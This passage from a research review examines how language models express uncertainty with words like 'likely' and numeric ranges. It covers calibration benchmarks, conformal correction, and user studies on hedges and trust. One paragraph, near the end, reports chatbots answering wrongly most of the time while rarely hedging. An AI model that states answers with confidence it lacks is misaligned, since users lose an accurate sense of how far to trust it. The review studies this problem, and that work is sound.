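One variant of the prompts required GPT-4 to compute the probability before choosing a word. This significantly improved only its agreement with the answer key, by a modest 0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations. If its main problem had been estimating the share without calculating it, doing the calculation should have helped more. Either it often got the calculation wrong, or it got a number and chose a word that the key doesn't allow for that number. The second would be evidence about how it uses the words, but the scores don't distinguish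 between the two. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, so its errors are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### Asking for a range with a number attached

A larger body of work asks models for ranges at a stated level of confidence. If a model gives a 90% range for each of many questions, about 90% of the ranges should contain the true answer. The share that actually do is called the coverage.

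Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (for the pennies, 10¹³), and the model had to give two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, so that the range from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ would contain the answer with the stated confidence. If it was sure enough of a single power, it could give the same number twice.

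The main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI. Their 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on average. Answers were restricted to whole powers of ten, but that cannot explain the shortfall, because a well-calibrated model would have to round its ranges outwards, which would raise its coverage above 99%.

Coverage also barely changed with the level requested. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o mini, along with two comparisons.

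| Requested level | Coverage of the ranges it wrote | Coverage of ranges built from its answer probabilities | Coverage if it considers a 65% slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 61.8% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 64.4% |

For the middle column, Epstein and colleagues asked for a single whole number and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. They took the most probable answers until their probabilities added up to the requested level, then used the smallest and largest of these answers as the ends of the range. The resulting ranges came much closer to their targets. GPT-4o mini's probabilities were therefore more spread out than the ranges it wrote, so part of the overconfidence must arise when it turns its uncertainty into a written range.

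*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) also found that a model's internal activations contain usable information about the spread of its answers. A small predictor trained on those activations produced 50%, 90% and 95% ranges that contained about those shares of the model's own sampled answers. This doesn't show that the ranges would contain the true value that often, because a model's answers can have a well-defined spread that is far too narrow.

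### The "perception tunnel"

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable distribution of possible answers but considers only a slice of it each time it answers. The slice holds a share *β* of the total probability, and its position varies at random from one attempt to the next. The model then gives a correct range for the slice, as if the slice were the whole distribution. If the full distribution is well calibrated, the coverage will be

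*β* × requested level.

The last column of the table applies this formula with *β* at 65%. It gives coverage between 58 and 65% at all three levels, close to what GPT-4o mini achieved. But this fit is weak support, because the value of 65% comes from the coverage it is supposed to explain, and a model that ignored the requested level would also produce coverage that varies just as little across the levels.

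The theory does make a more demanding prediction, that if the slices vary, someone can recover the full distribution by asking the same question many times. The lower end of the full distribution's 90% range should be the value that 5% of the model's lower ends fall below. With *β* at 65%, the model's lower ends fall anywhere from the 3.25% point to the 38.25% point of the full distribution. Five percent of them fall below the 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5% point, which is where the lower end of a 90% range belongs. The same reasoning works for the upper end and for any value of *β*. Epstein and colleagues prove this result but report no experiment that tests it on a model's answers.

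They did test a correction that needs no theory of the cause, called conformal prediction. It uses a set of questions with known answers to find out how far the model's ranges miss. For each question with true exponent *y*, the miss is

*s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*),

which is negative if the answer lies inside the range. With 500 such questions and a target of 90%, the method sorts the misses from smallest to largest, takes the 451st, and widens every new range by that amount at both ends. If the 451st miss is 2, a range from 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes one from 10² to 10⁸.

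This brought coverage close to the target for all three models. It also improved their average score by about 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, on a measure that adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing the true answer. The guarantee holds on average, for questions like those in the calibration set. Every range gets the same extra width, however hard the question, and the model itself is no better at judging its uncertainty.

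### Forecasts by newer models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 newer models 1,000 forecasting questions. The questions came from news articles and had numerical answers, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply, that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% range.

None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was last at 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors. Large quantities were the hardest, with most models' coverage falling from above 80% for answers between 1 and 10 to below 65% for answers above 100,000.

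GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave wider ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but the ranges were still too narrow, and the shortfall grew with the level requested. All 11 models also tended to give wider ranges, relative to the size of the quantity, when their estimates were further off, so the width of their ranges partly reflects how hard a question is for them.

The prompts closest to ordinary use left out the confidence level. Without it, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qin and Andriushchenko describe these ranges as less well calibrated, but there was no stated level to compare the coverage with. For 70% ranges, it would have been close to correct.

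Chatbots also give such ranges without being asked. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. It attached no probability to "plausible".

### A narrow range is not a narrow "likely"

In FermiEval, models' 90% ranges contained the correct answer only 63% of the time. These ranges may be narrow for a different reason than the narrow ranges that people call "likely". Teigen and colleagues showed participants the distribution and gave them a word to apply to it, whereas the models in FermiEval were given a probability and had to estimate the distribution themselves. A model that underestimates its uncertainty will give narrow ranges even if it understands "90%" perfectly and uses "likely" only for high probabilities.

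The same problem would arise if a model called its price ranges "likely" and only 40% of them contained the final price. As with single answers, the low figure could come from overconfidence or from the relative reading.

The ranges without a stated level are no easier to interpret. Their coverage of 67 to 68% is not good evidence that the models share the IPCC's threshold of 66% for "likely". The same two models achieved only about 75% when they were aiming for 90%, so they may have been aiming well above 68% here too. The task also asked for a prediction interval, and models may respond to that technical term differently than to a request for a "likely" price.

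Showing the model the distribution would remove most of this ambiguity. A researcher could give it the 13 bars of the cost graph, with their percentages, and ask for a 65% range and a "likely" range in separate conversations. The five central bars add up to about 65%. If the model gives those five bars for the 65% range but only the middle bar for the "likely" range, poor estimation cannot explain the difference. If it gives a single bar both times, it is mishandling the probabilities, and its "likely" range is hard to interpret.

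### A test with two ranges

A simpler version would use the question from Study 4a, "Would you characterize the following costs as likely or not likely?" The model would be given the 13 bars and asked about two ranges. The first is £100–110 million, the middle bar, which holds 15% of the distribution. The second is more than £130 million, the top four bars, which together hold 18%. There are four possible pairs of answers.

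| Centre (15%) | Upper tail (18%) | What predicts these answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not likely | Not likely | The high-probability reading, with any threshold from 50% to 66% |
| Likely | Not likely | The relative reading in its typicality form, because the centre is the tallest bar and the tail's bars average less than a third of its height |
| Likely | Likely | A low threshold such as 1/*n*, which is 7.7% for 13 bars, or a comparison of each range with its tallest single rival bar |
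| Not likely | Likely | A threshold between 15% and 18%, or a comparison of the two ranges' totals |

Most people chose "likely" for the centre and "not likely" for the tail. A model that followed Tang and colleagues' answer key would not call either one "likely", because 15% and 18% are both in the "unlikely" band.

Asking about two more ranges would guard against false conclusions. Costs above £80 million make up 83% of the distribution, so they are "likely" under the high-probability reading. If a model calls this range "not likely" as well, it may be biased towards that answer. Costs above £160 million, the top bar, make up less than 5% and are not "likely" under any rule in the table. A model that calls them "likely" probably gives that answer whatever the range.

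The researcher would also need to ask the model for the percentage chance of each of the same ranges, again in separate conversations, to rule out the inflated estimates that complicate the human results. A language model that can add up a list of percentages should answer 15% and 18%. If it does but still calls only the centre "likely", the relative reading is the better explanation.

The original road project is a poor choice of subject because a model's training data may include Teigen and colleagues' paper, as well as evidence that public works often go over budget. Using an invented product and new amounts would reduce both problems. A test could also assign the same percentages to 13 suppliers, listed in random order, one of which will win a contract. The supplier with 15% would be the most probable winner but would not be in the middle of a range. If a model calls the 15% cost range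 "likely" but not the 15% supplier, it is responding to the range's central position rather than to its lead over the alternatives.

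## How do users read a model's "likely", and which wordings prevent misreading?

A language model can use "likely" to mean "highly probable" or "more probable than any alternative", and its user can read the word either way. The consequences of each of the four combinations depend on what the user does next. Suppose the operator of the stopped machine can either order a part for fault A at once or pay a technician £100 to find the fault first. Ordering the wrong part costs £300 in all. Ordering at once is then cheaper on average only if the probability of fault A is above two thirds.

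A model that uses "likely" only for high probabilities would not apply it to fault A at 28%. The last two rows of the table are therefore for a different machine, where fault A has a 70% chance.

| Model uses "likely" for | Chance of fault A | User hears | User's choice | Average cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the leading candidate | 28% | "leading candidate" | technician | £100 | £100 |
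| the leading candidate | 28% | "about 70%" | order the part | £216 | £100 |
| a high probability | 70% | "about 70%" | order the part | £90 | £90 |
| a high probability | 70% | "leading candidate" | technician | £100 | £90 |

In the second row, the operator reads "likely" as about 70%, orders the part and loses £116 more on average than necessary. The opposite mismatch, in the last row, wastes only £10. These amounts depend on the invented prices. If the technician charged more than £153, the opposite mismatch would cost more than the first, so a user who reads "likely" as only "best guess" may be worse off where checking is slow or expensive.

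Harmful misunderstandings already occur between people, because they call an outcome "likely" by one standard and translate the word into a number by another. Whether this also happens between chatbots and their users is an open question. Experiments with users have mostly measured, more broadly, how much people trust a model's answer and how much its wording changes that trust.

### What models know and what users think they know

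In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' trust with the models' own probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered four-option exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered open-ended trivia questions. Across two experiments, 301 people in the United States read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the probability the model had assigned.

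On the exam questions, people mostly overestimated the models. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error of their estimates was about 0.29, whether they rated their own knowledge of the subject high or low. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUROC was about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

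In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the short one had 24 to 34 words, and the bare statement had about nine. People's trust rose with each step in stated confidence, but also with length. The extra text did not help them judge the answers, since their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

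Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model matched its words to its probabilities. They set two cut-offs for the model's probability and kept only the responses whose wording suited it, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Because this result comes from sorting existing responses, it still needs a test in which new participants see only matched wording. People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one.

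With fault A at 28%, a model that followed this rule would presumably write "I am not sure that it is fault A". That might stop the operator from ordering the part, but it leaves out the fact that fault A is the best place to start.

### "Most likely" and "I'm not sure"

"Most likely" literally means only that an outcome is more probable than any other. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer when it was introduced by different phrases. Steyvers and colleagues describe the experiment as a simulated trivia task without real model output.

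| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The trivia players relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure". But when fault A is the most probable fault, at 28%, "I'm not sure, maybe it's fault A" and "It's most likely fault A" are both true. If operators behaved like the trivia players, they would rely on the first wording 4% of the time and the second 84% of the time.

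All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 answers per phrase. The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore reflect a difference of only four answers, although an 80-point gap is too large to dismiss this way. The percentages also measure how often people relied on an answer. Someone might rely on an answer they think has a 40% chance of being right because nothing better is available, so the 84% for "most likely" doesn't show what probability people took the phrase to mean.

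In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedges help people reach correct answers. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

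| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with the unhedged AI. This is weak evidence that they are the better wording, because agreement also fell significantly within the group that saw impersonal hedges, from 84.7% on plain answers to 70.9% on hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant drop.

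Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges could still help because the AI was wrong half the time and participants could check its answers. About 93% of people without the AI searched the internet, compared with 19% of those with the unhedged AI. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same random hedges might have steered people away from correct answers.

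### Many outcomes, and an AI instead of a person

Steyvers and colleagues came closest to the ten-fault case, with four-option and open-ended questions. But their participants judged only the model's chosen answer, without seeing probabilities for the alternatives, and the phrases tested did not include "likely". Kim and colleagues used only yes-or-no questions. These experiments therefore can't show whether a user who reads "it is likely fault A" takes it to mean that A has a 70% chance or that A is the leading candidate.

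None of these studies presented the same phrase once as a person's and once as an AI's. Ulmer and colleagues give reasons to expect that people would respond differently to the two. People judge a human speaker partly by reputation and motive, and research on human speakers has found that confident ones lose more credibility when they turn out to be wrong than those who hedge. With a chatbot, people can assess only the response, and they often ask about subjects they don't know well enough to tell whether it is plausible.

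A participant in Kim and colleagues' study judged the AI's confidence as they would a person's, explaining that when it seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". First-person hedges did not make the AI seem more human on the researchers' scale, but they did reduce people's wish to use it again, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that wants returning users therefore has a reason to leave the hedges out.

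### Do chatbots mean 80% where people hear 65%?

Kejriwal (2026), in *‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI*, gives an example, not a measurement, of how users misread a model's "likely". The article says that, "for example", a model "might use" the word for an 80% probability while a human reader assumes about 65%. *Fortune* had already run the article under a headline that presents the example as a finding: "They mean 80% when they say 'likely' but humans hear 65%".

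Tang and colleagues do not report this pair of numbers in the text of the study behind the article. They give only the 15-point gap between GPT-4's median and the human median, without stating either median or which was higher. The middle half of the human answers, from the University of Illinois survey, ran from 65% to 75%, so if GPT-4's median was the higher one, it was between 80% and 90%. The example is therefore a plausible illustration of the measured gap.

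The experiment also differs from the situation in the headline. GPT-4 only translated the word into a number, and the people surveyed, mostly undergraduates, never read a chatbot's output. To measure how users interpret a model's "likely", researchers would need to have a model write the word and users read it.

For the newer models that Petridis and colleagues tested, the average gap is only a few points. Even a true gap of 15 points would be small compared with the one in the ten-fault example, and in the opposite direction. A user who takes "likely" to mean 65% when the model's estimate is 80% trusts the answer too little, whereas an operator who takes it to mean 70% for fault A trusts the answer 42 points too much. The operator would make this error even if the model also used "likely" to mean 70%.

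### Numbers beside the words

The official scales each include a published table of words and percentages to prevent misreading, but readers seldom consult it. In an online survey by Budescu and colleagues on the IPCC's wording, people opened the table only about one time in eight.

In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) showed 1,202 people a NATO table before they read an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. In one version, it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive. Another version added NATO's percentage range, and a third gave only the range. Other participants read that half would die. Everyone then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

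| Wording of a "likely" forecast | Best estimate within NATO's range | Answered exactly 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 39.9% | 23.3% |
| "likely (namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance)" | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| "60% - 90% chance" | 69.2% | 2.6% |

(The percentages combine the "likely" forecasts with the "unlikely" ones, for which the range was 10 to 40%.)

The group given only words had median estimates close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although participants had just seen the table. About one in nine of them answered roughly 50% and gave almost no range around it, compared with about one in 300 in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people do not connect probability words with numbers at all.

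The scenario may have exaggerated the problem. Its forecast referred to "half" of the civilians, which could have made people think of 50%. The forecast also concerned an amount, and exactly 500 survivors out of 1,000 would hardly ever be highly probable. Participants might have read "half" as "about half" or "at least half", which have different probabilities.

Printing numbers in the sentence also helps outside this scenario. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2019 experiment by Wintle and colleagues with the American intelligence scale. Among its 924 participants, average agreement with the official ranges was 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word and 32% when people had no guidance. Budescu and colleagues found the same advantage for the IPCC's terms, including in samples from 24 countries.

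Readers can still misread a probability word when the sentence includes its numeric range. Nearly a third of Mandel and Irwin's participants gave a best estimate outside the range shown on their screen. The range also describes what the word means in general, so a reader might wrongly take "60–90%" as the analyst's uncertainty about this particular forecast. Mandel and Irwin recommend replacing the word with a probability or range for the event itself.

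Researchers disagree about whether adding a word to a number does any harm. Mandel and Irwin found that the word made no difference to agreement. They also describe a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment, in which people overestimated the risks when given numbers alone, and overestimated them far more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number. By contrast, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?* reports that people made more accurate estimates from words and numbers together than from numbers alone.

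That last study is especially relevant because it used a which-outcome task. People usually prefer values at or beyond the high end with "unlikely", and they still did when "20% chance" followed the word. So a number can bring people's probability estimates closer to the intended one while the word still influences which outcome they think the sentence is about.

An official scale with numbers would label fault A "unlikely (10–40%)". This is accurate and would discourage the operator from ordering the part, but it doesn't show that A is the first fault to check. A model using the relative reading might write "likely (28%)", which would seem contradictory to a reader whose threshold for "likely" is 50%. None of these experiments tested how people resolve such a contradiction. Some might trust the number, and others might think it is a misprint.

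### Can training supply the right words and numbers?

A percentage helps readers only if it is reliable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three measures of a model's confidence: the probabilities of its output, the numbers it wrote and the words it used. The words were better calibrated than the other two and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking a model to replace "likely" with a percentage could therefore make its stated confidence less reliable, even though a percentage looks more precise.

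A model's tendency to favor certain answers can also distort probability estimates. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, asked for a random number between 1 and 10, may answer "7" more than 60% of the time, where an even choice would give 10%. A developer who took the share of 7s across repeated runs as a probability would badly overstate the chance of a 7.

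Models often don't hedge at all. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to such overconfidence, because developers tune models on human preferences and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations.

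Developers can also train a model to express confidence that matches its accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues trace how later work built on two approaches from 2022. Lin and colleagues had a model state its confidence as a percentage, then trained it further to bring those percentages closer to its accuracy. Mielke and colleagues used a separate predictor to estimate whether an answer was right, then used that estimate to adjust how confidently the model phrased the answer.

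In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues (2024) rewarded a version of Llama 2 for writing texts that enabled a reader to make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. This suits the problem of "likely" better than calibrating the model's statements, because a word that misleads the reader lowers the reward even if the model has used it consistently.

Later work has collected the human judgements needed for such training. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers had a language model write 50 versions of the same answer to a question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to a refusal to answer. People then annotated the expressions, and the researchers used the dataset to benchmark the confidence models convey in words.

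These methods concern the probability that an answer is correct. A perfectly calibrated model would learn to sound doubtful about fault A, but it would sound equally doubtful whether the most likely alternative had a probability of 8% or 64%. A reward based on readers' forecasts could do more if readers also had to forecast the alternatives. To estimate the chance of fault C, readers would need to know how the other 72% is divided, so a model would earn a higher reward by including that information. This is an inference from how the reward works and would need its own test.

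### Two answers rewritten

An answer can avoid the ambiguity by giving the rank and the probability separately. For the ten faults, a model could write:

> Fault A is the best single guess, but its chance is only about 28%. There is a 72% chance that the cause is one of the other nine faults, at about 8% each. I suggest finding the fault before you order a part.

For the invented rain forecast, in which 5 mm was the most probable amount:

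> Rain is almost certain (95%). The most probable amount, to the nearest millimetre, is 5 mm, but the chance of that amount is only 18%. There is a 70% chance of 3 to 7 mm.

Neither answer uses "likely", and neither depends on a threshold. The rain answer also states separately that it will rain, which amount is most probable, and which range is highly probable. Studies have tested parts of these answers on readers, but not the complete sentences.

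| Part of the answer | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| The rank, as in "best single guess" | Indirect. People relied on "most likely" as often as on "I am sure", so the rank should not stand alone. |
| The leading outcome's own probability | Good for numerical ranges in forecasts and reports about one event. The experiments did not use a chatbot's answer with many outcomes. |
| The total for the alternatives, "72%" | None in the user studies. |
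| The split among the alternatives, "about 8% each" | Indirect. In raffles, evenly matched rivals made people feel more certain of the leading outcome but hardly changed their percentages. |
| The advice to find the fault first | None in the user studies. |

The raffle results suggest two precautions. When a model shows how probability is split among the alternatives, it should also give the percentage for the most likely fault, because people's numerical answers were steadier than their verbal ones. It should not separately list faults that have almost no chance, since adding very unlikely alternatives often made the favourite seem more likely. It can name the serious alternatives and give one combined figure for the rest.

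Longer wording is also a risk, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised trust without improving judgement. The rewritten fault answer has about 40 words, while "It is likely fault A" has five. The effect may not carry over, though, because the extra words in the study mostly gave reasons for the answer, and the extra words here give reasons to doubt it.

A model without trustworthy numbers can still separate the two claims in words: "It is probably not fault A, but A is the best place to start, because no other single fault is more likely." The sentence is true if "probably" means more than 50%, and it also gives A's rank. Some readers may be confused to hear that the best guess is probably wrong.

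In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could show each person one of four answers about the same machine: "It is likely fault A", "Fault A is the most likely fault", "Fault A, 28%" or the full rewritten version without its advice. They would tell half the people that the answer came from a chatbot and the other half that it came from a mechanic. Each person would then estimate the chance of fault A and choose between ordering the part and paying the technician, at the prices given earlier. The estimates would show which wording brings people closest to 28%, and the choices would show whether the wording also changes what they do.
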